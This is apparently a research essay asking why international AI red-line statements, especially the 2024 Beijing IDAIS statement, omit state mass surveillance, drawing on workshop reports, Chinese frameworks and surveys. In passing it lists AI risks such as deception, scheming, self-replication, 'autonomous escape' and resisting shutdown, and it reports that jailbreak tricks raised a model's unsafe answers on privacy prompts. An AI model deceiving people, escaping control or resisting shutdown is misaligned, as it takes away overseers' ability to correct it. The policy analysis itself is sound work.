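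Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, made a Chinese case for red lines at the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before he signed the Shanghai statement. In a speech published by Concordia AI, he invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that AI's future is uncertain, the stakes are high and progress may be exponential. He described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". Mass surveillance could fit that description, but it fits his argument less easily because face-recognition cameras already exist. His reasoning leads naturally to a list of future catastrophes, and it would also suit someone who wanted to avoid talking about the present.

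Gardels, whose institute hosted the Venice meeting, prints its three recommendations in full but doesn't describe the discussion behind them. He sees cautious scientists in conflict with technology companies and national security interests. He doesn't distinguish between democracies and authoritarian states on this point, and refers to security concerns "in both East and West".

None of these people mentions a proposal for a red line on surveillance at Beijing or any other IDAIS meeting, or describes a decision to keep the subject off the agenda.

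### How similar dialogues choose their topics

Seven weeks after the Beijing meeting, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, listed subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without giving away sensitive information. They screened out topics that might spread the knowledge needed to build dangerous AI or reveal how advanced a country's systems were. The topics they kept included agreeing on red lines and working out which risks are best dealt with nationally, which is much the same distinction as Cizem's.

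Human rights play no part in this test. A simple ban on mass surveillance would probably pass it, as long as nobody went into detail about what their country's systems could do. So if organisers were avoiding surveillance, they needed a reason other than protecting secrets. Guest and Williams also note that some American policymakers complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to have a dialogue. They mention this only as a reason why some readers might distrust such talks. The usual explanation for the Beijing list is a specific version of this complaint.

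Americans also go to China with narrow agendas. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three policy specialists, travelled there to discuss AI two weeks before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. They report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they "made the American case" on loss of control, which they consider one of the most consequential risks of our time. They went as researchers and policy practitioners, not for their government. Their trip shows that a focus on runaway AI can come from the American side, though visitors who want a productive conversation will naturally choose a subject their hosts are willing to discuss.

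### Reading the silence

The Chatham House rule, which Guest and colleagues recommend, keeps speakers' identities confidential but allows participants to report what was said. If IDAIS follows it, a participant could still report that someone proposed including surveillance and the group decided against it. No participant is known to have done so, which is weak evidence that this did not happen.

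The participants' silence is weak evidence, because the group is so small. The Beijing signatories' names are public, so if someone said that a Chinese colleague had objected to a proposed red line on surveillance, there would be only 13 candidates. Such reports could embarrass an objector abroad and do a Chinese supporter of the proposal more serious harm at home. Participants who value their relationships with these colleagues, or who hope to be invited again, have good reason to say nothing.

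Guest and colleagues admit that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", though they think it worthwhile for this kind of dialogue. They also describe how Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, invited journalists to it. He believed that this had kept its recommendations from looking like the work of a secretive group. Reporters at the Beijing meeting could have established whether anyone proposed a red line on surveillance, but some of the Chinese participants might then have said less or stayed away.

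Other dialogues between the two countries are similarly guarded. Before a closed meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand in 2024, two Americans involved told DefenseScoop (2024) what they expected from it, but asked the outlet to hold the story until the meeting was over to "protect the process". They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who wouldn't be named. Some conversations don't produce a joint statement. Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings during the Shanghai conference of July 2025, according to Concordia AI. IDAIS met on the sidelines of the same conference.

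The invented numbers used earlier show roughly how much the silence should lower a reader's estimate that bargaining took place. A reader who started at 50% would be at about 63% after comparing the texts. If bargaining would have produced a public witness one time in five, the lack of one lowers the estimate to about 57%. If confidentiality cuts that chance to one in fifty, the estimate falls only to about 62%. The right figure depends on how discreet the participants are, which outsiders can't observe.

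An organiser could say, without naming anyone, whether any draft of the Beijing statement contained a line on surveillance. Nobody is known to have asked the organisers this. If they were asked and declined to answer, their silence would be stronger evidence than it is now.

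## Which red lines later workshops agreed on

The Beijing drafters may never say whether they considered surveillance. Since September 2025, the organisers of the Global Call have been asking other groups of experts what AI should never do, at workshops where nobody had to sign anything. If these groups also drop surveillance from the list, a Chinese veto isn't needed to explain its absence from the Beijing statement.

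Experts at the London workshop proposed a red line on political surveillance, but the organisers did not mention surveillance when they later summed up what all the workshops had in common.

### Six workshops in five countries

The organisers held the six workshops within six months of the launch, mostly alongside bigger events.

| Workshop | Date | Attendance given by the organisers | China-based participants |
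|---|---|---|---|
| New York, around the UN General Assembly | October 2025 | None | Unknown |
| London, Athens Roundtable | 4 December 2025 | 76 experts from 16 countries | Unknown; none among the day's 14 named speakers |
| Singapore, AAAI research conference | Early 2026 | None | Unknown |
| Delhi, beside the AI Impact Summit | 18 February 2026 | Nine named speakers | Unknown; none among the speakers |
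| Paris, IASEAI conference at UNESCO | Late February 2026 | None | Unknown |
| Paris, Sciences Po | Early 2026 | None | Unknown |

The last column is disappointing because a row of zeros would make the comparison stronger. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists representatives from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, but none from China or the United States. The organisers also mention researchers from leading AI companies "in both the US and the East", which could mean China, Japan, South Korea or somewhere else. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the Call, is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

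The available information about speakers suggests that the London and Delhi events had little Chinese involvement. The 14 people named in The Future Society's summary of the London event, *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), include a NATO official, India's high commissioner and an Anthropic executive. In Delhi, three of the nine speakers came from the two groups that manage the campaign. The other six were an adviser to the Vatican, a Danish ambassador, a member of the European Parliament and officials from Brazil, Japan and Singapore, according to AI Safety Connect, which co-hosted the day.

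Attendance is also weaker evidence of agreement than it was in Beijing, because the workshops had no joint statement to sign. A Chinese scientist who disliked a proposal could argue against it but had no signature to withhold, and the organisers could still record the proposal.

### Six subjects that came up every time

The organisers say the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop:

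- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The workshops did not arrive at these red lines entirely independently. The same organisations ran the series, which started from a campaign that had already published a set of examples. The stated purpose in Delhi was to find "areas of convergence across jurisdictions", which encourages participants to name red lines they expect others to accept. The organisers also decided how to group the participants' suggestions into domains.

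The list is a poor fit for two of the innocent explanations of the Beijing statement. The first is a mandate limited to catastrophic risk. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fit that mandate, but the list also includes children's safety, which concerns harm to individual children. The list could therefore have included surveillance too, so the mandate can't explain why it was left out. The second explanation, a preference for rules about AI behaviour, can't explain the omission either, since a ban on autonomous weapons is a rule about what armies may do.

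A duller explanation is that a subject has to come up at all six workshops to make the list. Suppose each workshop has an 80% chance of raising surveillance, independently of the others. The chance that all six raise it is then:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

So a subject that most workshops discussed would still be left off the list about three times in four. Even with a 90% chance of being raised at each workshop, it would be left off nearly half the time. These percentages are invented, and the workshops weren't really independent, so a subject raised at one was more likely to come up at the others. Still, a subject's absence from the list doesn't show that it was never raised, and surveillance was certainly raised in London.

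### What the experts in London proposed

The Athens Roundtable is an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society, one of the campaign's lead organisations, runs it with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. The 2025 meeting took place in London. Its closed afternoon session on red lines had 76 participants from governments, companies, civil society and universities, including staff of national AI safety institutes.

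The facilitators split participants into groups and asked them which AI risks should never be permitted, rather than giving them a list to approve. The groups then considered whether a ban on each would be politically feasible, whether anyone could measure a breach and whether the terms were clear enough. The Future Society transcribed and anonymised the discussions, then analysed them using a software platform.

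The resulting report, by The Future Society, has seven domains. Five correspond to the campaign's six, because the London workshop combined manipulation and children's safety into one. The other two are autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

On human rights and justice, participants described predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. They worried that the authorities could single people out precisely and suppress dissent "under the guise of public safety". They discussed a narrower red line, which would forbid using AI to monitor, profile or target people "based on political beliefs, associations, or lawful expression". It explicitly covers reusing public surveillance infrastructure for this purpose.

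This is a use red line, and in one way it is more useful than the FAQ's ban on "mass surveillance", because it specifies the forbidden conduct. A police force that used camera footage to identify everyone at a lawful protest would breach it. But it doesn't ban mass surveillance. A city could film every street and recognise every face, as long as it used the results only to catch burglars. The word "lawful" creates another loophole, because a government that has outlawed a kind of speech could claim it was only watching criminals. A Chinese official might find this line easier to accept than its title, "AI for political surveillance & policing", suggests.

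Participants discussed three other red lines in the same domain. One would stop AI from deciding criminal sentences or life-altering legal matters such as taking children from their parents. Another would give people a way to challenge AI-influenced decisions that affect them. The last would reject "intent-based" justifications for gathering data on whole populations, so a company or state couldn't defend the collection by citing good intentions. This line is arguably closer to a limit on mass monitoring than the surveillance line itself.

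The Future Society writes that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus" but gathered notable support in the group discussions. This caveat also covers the lines on weapons and loss of control, so surveillance had no visibly lower status in London. The Future Society gives no votes and no breakdown by proposal or country, which makes it impossible to tell how many participants supported the line on surveillance.

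The participants said that geopolitical constraints limit how far red lines based on human rights can reach, particularly in a world with non-democratic states and weak enforcement. Some similarly doubted that UN talks on autonomous weapons would work with so many non-democratic states taking part. The report names China only in other contexts, such as the need for the United States and China to coordinate on any universal red line about loss of control.

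These remarks are the best evidence so far that people who draft red lines expect authoritarian governments to resist the ones about rights. That expectation doesn't necessarily keep drafters from proposing a red line, since the experts in London foresaw the objection and proposed theirs anyway. However, they weren't guests of the Beijing Academy of AI and didn't need anyone from Beijing to sign.

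### How the proposal got lost

Both of the extra London domains are missing from the campaign's list of six. The campaign treats attacks on critical infrastructure as part of offensive cyber, so its list still partly covers that domain. Human rights and justice has no equivalent on the list. Some of its content could fit under mass manipulation, since the London participants saw the collection of population-level data as a major driver of manipulation. But that category wouldn't cover police surveillance of dissidents that doesn't try to change their minds.

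The organisers used the London material. The current FAQ's example on children's safety calls for child-rights impact assessments before deployment and monitoring afterwards, because the harms are cumulative and may not be immediately visible. The London report calls for the same two measures for very similar reasons. The FAQ's examples on superhuman persuasion and on cyberattacks that outpace defenders also resemble those in the London report. The organisers didn't use the London material on surveillance, although the workshop had produced a more precise version of that red line.

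A decent reason to keep the old surveillance example is that a new one would have lost UNESCO's backing. The sharper line may also have seemed harder to get accepted in Beijing, Delhi or London.

Short summaries of long discussions leave things out for reasons that aren't political. The Future Society's overview of the London event mentions weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and manipulation as examples of what participants discussed. It omits human rights, but it also omits loss of control, which the Beijing scientists cared about most and Chinese officials have been happy to discuss. A Chinese veto is therefore an implausible explanation for the omission of loss of control.

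The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) gives a similar list of four main areas of concern in an event notice that cites the Global Call: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. This is weaker evidence than the workshops because China's legislature is an IPU member.

Human rights groups approach red lines differently. Global Partners Digital's *Priorities for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines, but it treats them as an application of existing human rights law, so it naturally names mass surveillance as the first harm. A few days later, 180 people met at the UN in Geneva for a day to discuss both red lines and human rights checks on AI products, as Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes. Whether surveillance is included seems to depend at least as much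 on who sets the agenda as on the participants' nationalities.

### Surveillance bans in twenty jurisdictions

Perhaps surveillance was left off the list because governments outside China don't want to ban it either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check. It defines "middle powers" as places that host no developer of the most advanced models but influence how such models are used and regulated. This definition excludes the United States and China. The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK.

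The researchers read the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They coded each provision separately. An AI model proposed many of the codes, and a researcher checked each against the source. They included an instrument only if it defined general-purpose AI or responded to risks specific to it. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret and a missing rule can't be distinguished from an unpublished one.

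Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. Fifteen fall under London's human rights and justice domain, and 12 of those concern surveillance.

Surveillance accounts for twelve of the 127, while the same jurisdictions have only one prohibition on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. If the workshops had only collected what governments already ban, surveillance would have made the list ahead of both. Schwab and colleagues explain the pattern by legal history, arguing that lawmakers ban things most readily where they can build on existing criminal law, online safety rules or rights law.

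At least eight of the twelve surveillance bans are in the EU's AI Act, which restricts the scraping of facial images, the use of biometric data to infer political opinions, and real-time biometric identification. The other jurisdictions have at most four between them. This is weak evidence that they agree on surveillance, though they agree even less on cyberattacks, which did make the list.

Nine in ten of the EU prohibitions in the study also fall short of being red lines in the campaign's sense, because they permit the conduct in some circumstances. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so European governments have restricted a good deal of surveillance by police and companies but not by their own intelligence services. An absolute ban on mass surveillance might meet resistance from the French or British government as well as the Chinese one, and an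 organiser looking for red lines that everyone could accept would have to account for all three.

The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, accounts for ten of the 24 capability bans, mostly through non-binding ethics documents. A government can promise that machines will never deceive or injure people of their own accord without giving up any of its own powers. That may help explain why countries with different political systems so readily adopt red lines on AI behaviour.

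Schwab and colleagues also compared their 127 prohibitions with both lists of domains. London's domains cover 54% of the prohibitions and the campaign's six cover 43%, a gap of roughly fourteen prohibitions. The gap exists mainly because the campaign's list has no counterpart to London's human rights and justice domain. Nine of the twelve surveillance bans fit none of the campaign's domains, including the eight from the AI Act, which make up the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample.

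The researchers place the omission in the domains on which the workshops converged, not in the campaign's own position, since the campaign still gives mass surveillance as an example of a red line. One of the researchers works at The Future Society, and they thank Segerie and Niki Iliadis, the Call's two lead organisers, for their help. These connections could have made them charitable in describing the gap, but they did publish it, with numbers.

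### Whether the gap needs China

The workshops left surveillance off their list of red lines even though no Chinese participant had the power to remove it. The organisers didn't need anyone to sign their list of six domains. They had heard a surveillance proposal from experts in London, and they knew of the EU's bans (Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's chief negotiators, spoke in Delhi). The absence of surveillance from the Beijing statement therefore does not by itself show Chinese pressure.

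But China can influence a list without having a veto. The campaign wants a global agreement, and its organisers cite Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who support binding guardrails. People working towards a deal that includes China may drop what they expect China to refuse, even when no one from China is present. The remarks in London about non-democratic states show that this reasoning could have occurred to people there. The workshops are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that surveillance was bargained away than against the idea that it was left out because people expected China to refuse.

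The evidence may slightly favour anticipated refusal, the idea that people leave out red lines they expect absent governments to reject. European legislators, who didn't need agreement from anyone outside Europe, wrote eight surveillance bans into binding law, and experts answering an open question in London proposed another. Surveillance dropped out only when the organisers looked for common ground across all the workshops as a step towards a worldwide agreement. That roughly fits anticipated refusal, but we would see the same pattern if surveillance divided governments everywhere, including democratic ones. The published record of the workshops doesn't show which explanation is right.

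## What Chinese scientists say about surveillance at home

Documents that Chinese scientists draft themselves are the obvious place to look for a reason to expect them to refuse a red line on surveillance. These documents discuss privacy fairly often but hardly ever mention surveillance by the state. The omission is hard to explain, because scientists who were afraid to raise the subject and scientists who weren't interested in it would both leave it out.

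### Privacy principles that leave out the state

Zeng Yi was writing about AI and privacy almost five years before the Beijing meeting. He led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 15 short principles that the Beijing Academy of AI released in May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University and several national research institutes endorsed them the same day.

The drafters ask for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". They also want people affected by an AI system to give informed consent to its effects on their rights and interests, and to be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. Taken literally, the consent principle would rule out face recognition on a public street, because passers-by can't practically be asked for consent. The drafters don't draw that conclusion, and they don't mention cameras or the police.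 The closest they come to a red line is saying that nobody should use AI against human beings or to harm them, which is too general to show what surveillance, if any, they would prohibit.

Zeng had foreign readers in mind, and the wording on privacy may partly reflect that. He described the principles as a sign of "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Mentioning privacy wasn't daring in China either. Three weeks later, the central government included it among the eight principles in its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

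The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence came closer to the subject of state monitoring in March 2020, when it helped run a public survey on face recognition during the Covid-19 pandemic. The academy's survey notice, *Facial Recognition and Public Health Management Survey* (2020), credits the technology with an active role in "national and social security" and in controlling epidemics. It also warns of "hidden dangers" to privacy and calls for legal and agile governance of any use that involves personal information.

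The academy's notice supports regulating face recognition rather than banning it. Four years later, the academy co-hosted the Beijing meeting. Readers of the notice could reasonably have expected the academy to accept a rule with exceptions for public security and to object to a ban without them.

### Red lines from Chinese laboratories

Chinese institutions have also written their own red lines. In July 2025, the month IDAIS met in Shanghai, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that one red line on biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

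The laboratory then tested 18 models, Chinese and Western, against the framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

The evaluation covers most of the Beijing list in more technical terms. Its clearest addition is the manipulation of people rather than surveillance. No model crossed a red line, though most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

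The researchers say they chose risks that could threaten "public health, national security, and societal stability". Chinese officials would describe a police camera network as a way to protect the last two. Surveillance is therefore never a candidate under that criterion, so nobody has to reject it. But American AI companies also leave surveillance out of their safety frameworks, which have no such wording, so the omission is normal for this kind of document.

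In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai added a companion framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the red lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Brian Tse and Z.ai had both signed the Global Call, but the new framework does not make the Call's surveillance example a red line.

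Tse and his co-authors treat privacy as a benefit of open weights, since a hospital, for example, can run a model on its own premises and keep patients' records there. They also see a danger, because developers can't monitor how people use a model after releasing it. A security agency could also run the model on its own premises and use it to search intercepted messages without the developer knowing. Their most capable class of threat, "well-resourced actors", could include such an agency, but they define it only by skill, data, money and computing power.

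Zeng's institute has gone further with *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models for 94 kinds of risk and has Zeng as a corresponding author. Its privacy prompts check whether a model will help someone stalk a person, expose an identity or design "unauthorized large-scale data collection without consent". The DeepSeek model V3.2-Speciale gave unsafe answers to 26% of these prompts when the researchers asked directly, and to 54% when they used tricks to get round its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave none in either case.

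A Beijing institute is therefore testing whether AI systems refuse to help with one form of mass monitoring. As in the World Economic Forum's list, the word "unauthorized" allows for state monitoring. Zeng's earlier paper with Guan included mass surveillance in a list about existential risk. Tong and colleagues instead put large-scale data collection under basic content safety, and describe catastrophic risks as scenarios such as loss of control and self-replication.

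The benchmark also tests for misinformation, including "historical or political distortion". A censor could apply that label to an accurate account of events the Communist Party prefers not to discuss. A model could thus lose points both for helping to spy on people and for telling them about their own history.

### Statements without prohibitions

Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chair the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net. It launched in 2025 under an alliance of scientific organisations from countries in China's Belt and Road programme. Xue Lan sits on its advisory board. The network's expert members include two other IDAIS signatories, Yang Yaodong and Lu Chaochao, and researchers from Germany, Brazil and Russia.

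AIR Net's founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), describes scientists' duties to anticipate and report ethical risks, advise governments, listen to the public, and discuss with them what AI should be used for and "how it ought not to be used". It gives no examples of uses to avoid. It leaves out self-replication and weapons as well as surveillance, so the omission is no sign of particular sensitivity about surveillance.

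An initiative from 16 Chinese scientific societies, including the China Computer Federation, is more informative. The societies want safety to be a "bottom-line requirement" and AI to stay under human control, according to the China Daily report *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026). They name loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as systemic risks. They are also concerned about algorithm abuse, false information, model manipulation and "privacy leaks".

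A leak happens when whoever holds data loses control of it, and the remedy is better security. But a ministry with excellent security could record everyone's movements for years without leaking anything. Someone who thinks of privacy as preventing leaks can sincerely care about it and still see no problem with a camera network.

The societies also ask for respect for different social systems, and for each country's right to make policies "suited to their national conditions". A universal ban on mass surveillance is harder to reconcile with this than a ban on self-replicating AI, because no country's social system depends on self-replicating AI. Of all the Chinese documents, this one gives the clearest reason to expect official scientific bodies to object to a surveillance ban, but it dates from April 2026 and couldn't have influenced the organisers in 2024.

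At least one Chinese project may have to address the disagreement openly. In January 2026, Peking University scholars launched a study of AI guardrails that will map where countries' rules agree and differ. Wang Dong, one of the study's leaders, said that countries still differ over "boundaries for technology" but didn't say which ones, according to a paraphrase in *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026, China Daily).

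### What the public tells pollsters

Ordinary Chinese people have told pollsters for years that they worry about face recognition, often in surveys by state media. The state broadcaster CCTV ran one with the research arm of the internet company Tencent (TechNode, 2018). A think tank attached to the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily ran another, reported in Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*. The Beijing News, also a state outlet, asked about the use of face recognition in shops and other commercial premises, according to The Star's *Survey* (2021).

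*Fear of nothing to hide?*, an academic study listed by Fudan University, is about the government's cameras. It combines a national survey with data on where face-recognition cameras are.

| Survey | Respondents | Who is watching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV and Tencent | 8,000 | Not specified; AI in general | 76.3% saw AI as a threat to privacy |
| Southern Metropolis Daily's think tank | 6,152 | Whoever holds the data | 80% worried about leaks through poor security |
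| The Beijing News | 1,515 | Businesses | 87.46% opposed face recognition in commercial areas |
| *Fear of nothing to hide?* | National survey | Government | Cameras did not raise privacy concerns, and most people accepted them |

The samples, dates and questions differ too much for the exact gaps between figures to be meaningful, but the contrast between the last two rows is large. People who object to cameras in a shopping centre seem to accept police cameras outside it.

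Respondents may trust the government more than they trust shops. They may also be choosing their answers carefully, because complaining to a stranger about a supermarket carries no risk, while complaining about the police might. Such caution would inflate the share of people who say they accept government cameras. The study's other finding compares people who have more cameras around them with people who have fewer, so caution would distort it less, unless living among cameras makes people more cautious.

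The sample closest to the signatories' own surroundings comes from Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*), who questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, a month after the Beijing meeting. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. These answers show optimism about AI as a whole but are weak evidence of what the students think about police cameras.

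Senior AI researchers are harder to study. No published poll is known to have asked them about state surveillance. A poll of the 13 China-based signatories in Beijing could hardly be anonymous, so their answers would have little value.

### Criticism of companies and criticism of the state

Chinese legal scholars have been blunter than the AI scientists. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law academic in Hangzhou, sued a safari park that had started requiring season-ticket holders to use face recognition. A court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him a small sum. Chinese newspapers could cover the case widely without much risk because the defendant was a business.

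Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, has criticised the authorities themselves. In 2019 she published an essay against a plan to use face recognition at security checks in Beijing's subway. In 2024 she attacked a government proposal for a national internet ID in a post on the social media platform Weibo, comparing it to fitting everyone with a device that monitors what they do online. The post soon disappeared.

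Lao's university, Tsinghua, also employs Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. She was still a professor there five years after the subway essay, so a Tsinghua academic can evidently criticise state surveillance and keep her job, although the criticism may be removed, as her later post was. She was also a lawyer discussing a specific Chinese measure with Chinese readers, in her own field. A computer scientist who signed a similar criticism at a meeting with foreigners would have less relevant expertise, and critics could accuse him of helping outsiders to attack China.

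Chinese law makes a similar distinction between companies and the state. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people substantial rights over what companies do with their data. It also applies to state bodies, but permits cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them. A scientist can therefore accurately praise the law for protecting privacy without criticizing police cameras.

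Companies and the state are hard to separate in practice. *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents research by the economists Noam Yuchtman and David Yang on a feedback loop between state surveillance and the companies that make face-recognition software. Part of China's AI industry makes money from surveillance, so people with a stake in that business have a reason other than fear to stay silent.

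Yao, one of the signatories, founded an elite undergraduate class at Tsinghua that supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups, according to Singer and colleagues. Three of its graduates founded Megvii, one of the country's best-known face-recognition companies. If Yao signed a ban on mass surveillance, he would be condemning work that some of his former students do, though he isn't responsible for Megvii's business.

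### Advisers and their employers

The four main signatories have government roles that would make it risky for them to publicly oppose its policy, and some of them helped to write that policy. Singer and colleagues note that Xue chaired the advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published national ethical norms for AI in 2021. Those norms included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. When Xue later signed red lines on runaway AI, he was repeating a principle from a document he had overseen. A red line on state surveillance would have put him at odds with the government he advises.

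University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and Singer and colleagues explain that this keeps research priorities in line with national aims. A professor who has worked in this system for 30 years knows which signature would lead to an awkward conversation with the president's office, so nobody has to issue an order about a particular statement.

Scientists face further limits when they deal with foreigners. Academics at public universities normally need their employer's approval for official trips abroad. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security, and its broad wording could easily include details of how Chinese police use AI. Scientists can discuss a hypothetical superintelligence with foreigners at much less risk.

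These constraints affect what people say in a meeting as well as what they sign. A Chinese scientist who privately wanted a red line on surveillance would have had to explain, in front of foreigners and a government-funded co-host, which practices it should cover.

### What "AI safety" means in official documents

The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security, and officials use it for controlling both information and machines. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, guided the country's main AI safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Leading research laboratories contributed to it. Scientists who worry about runaway AI therefore write about it under the same term as officials who police the internet.

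A national standard from 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 risks. It lists violations of "core socialist values" first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write. Some test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

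Although the sample questions are for chatbots, a scientist who knows them can guess how an official might classify a statement that calls state surveillance a human rights violation. Colville also found that 10 of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety gave input on the standard, which includes political safeguards.

Z.ai later signed the Global Call. When Colville asked its chatbot about Taiwan's democratisation, the chatbot replied that there was "no such thing". The company may sincerely support a ban on mass surveillance, but it also has to sell a product that passes these tests, so its signature is poor evidence of what it would do if supporting the ban conflicted with selling the product.

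Official safety work includes privacy. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*, the committee that drafts the standards lists "AI data security and personal information protection" among its priorities for 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the same committee recommends automated, real-time monitoring of what people type into AI services and what they get back. Such recommendations are not unique to China. The signatories of the London statement also asked companies to monitor users for misuse, though in China misuse can include political speech.

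In recent years, the official meaning of AI safety has broadened and is now closer to the Beijing list. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, write that current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and recommend mandatory tests for catastrophic risks. The September 2026 version of the committee's framework discusses AI systems that improve themselves, deceive people and resist being shut down, according to MIRI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same month that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

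### Xue and Zeng on Capitol Hill

The record of Chinese scientists doesn't fit very well with the idea that they choose runaway AI as a topic because other topics are closed to them. Zeng already called for research on the risks of superintelligence in his 2019 principles, and in July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In an interview published in March 2024, the month of the Beijing meeting, he said a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

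Singer and colleagues trace such concerns among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s and find that they appeared in policy only in 2021. Raising them early never put the scientists in much danger, however. China's ambassador warned the Security Council in July 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse", and Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control in July 2026.

At the end of April 2026, Xue and Zeng spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in Washington about AI and human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired it, so no Chinese host controlled the agenda. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, an uncomfortable message for a government that is counting on AI for economic growth.

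Sanders asked Xue what China was doing to regulate the risks of AI. Xue said regulators write provisional rules quickly, revise them as the technology changes, and punish heavily only where there is a clear danger to the public interest. He named the Personal Information Protection Law as one of the system's foundations and conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems". The exchange appears in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads.

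He didn't say what the weaknesses were, and Sanders didn't ask. In the published exchange, the senator and the Chinese government adviser discussed the regulation of AI in China, but neither mentioned police cameras. Sanders didn't need a Chinese signature that day, but he had other reasons not to raise surveillance, because he wanted cooperation with China and had called the meeting to discuss extinction.

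Xue also explained why he thinks the two countries can work together on guardrails: "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." Like Su Cizem's examples of cross-border risks, that reasoning applies to engineered viruses and runaway AI but not to surveillance cameras in Chengdu. It would lead him to leave surveillance off the list even if he were free to say anything.

### Fear, indifference or approval

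A Chinese scientist who never mentions state surveillance may be afraid to, may not care about it, or may approve of it. Western accounts tend to consider only the first two explanations. The third deserves more weight, because many people in the Fudan-listed study accepted government cameras and the Beijing Academy of AI readily credited face recognition with a role in national security.

A scientist's public silence about state surveillance is weak evidence of whether it privately troubles him, for the same reason that silence revealed little about the drafting in Beijing. If a troubled scientist had a 2% chance of ever saying so in public (an invented figure) and an untroubled one had no chance, decades of silence would lower a reader's estimate that a scientist was troubled only from 50% to 49.5%.

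The subjects these scientists do write about are a better guide, and they differ from person to person. Yao, a theoretical computer scientist, has public warnings that are about deception and extinction. He could simply be uninterested in surveillance, and nothing he has published requires fear to explain his silence on it. Ya-Qin Zhang's case is similar.

Xue has not said what he thinks of how China's privacy law treats the police, and indifference is unlikely to be the reason. He has spent his career on technology policy and cited the law without prompting in Washington, so he must have a view. His silence looks like either approval or caution, but it doesn't show which, because his job would keep him quiet in both cases.

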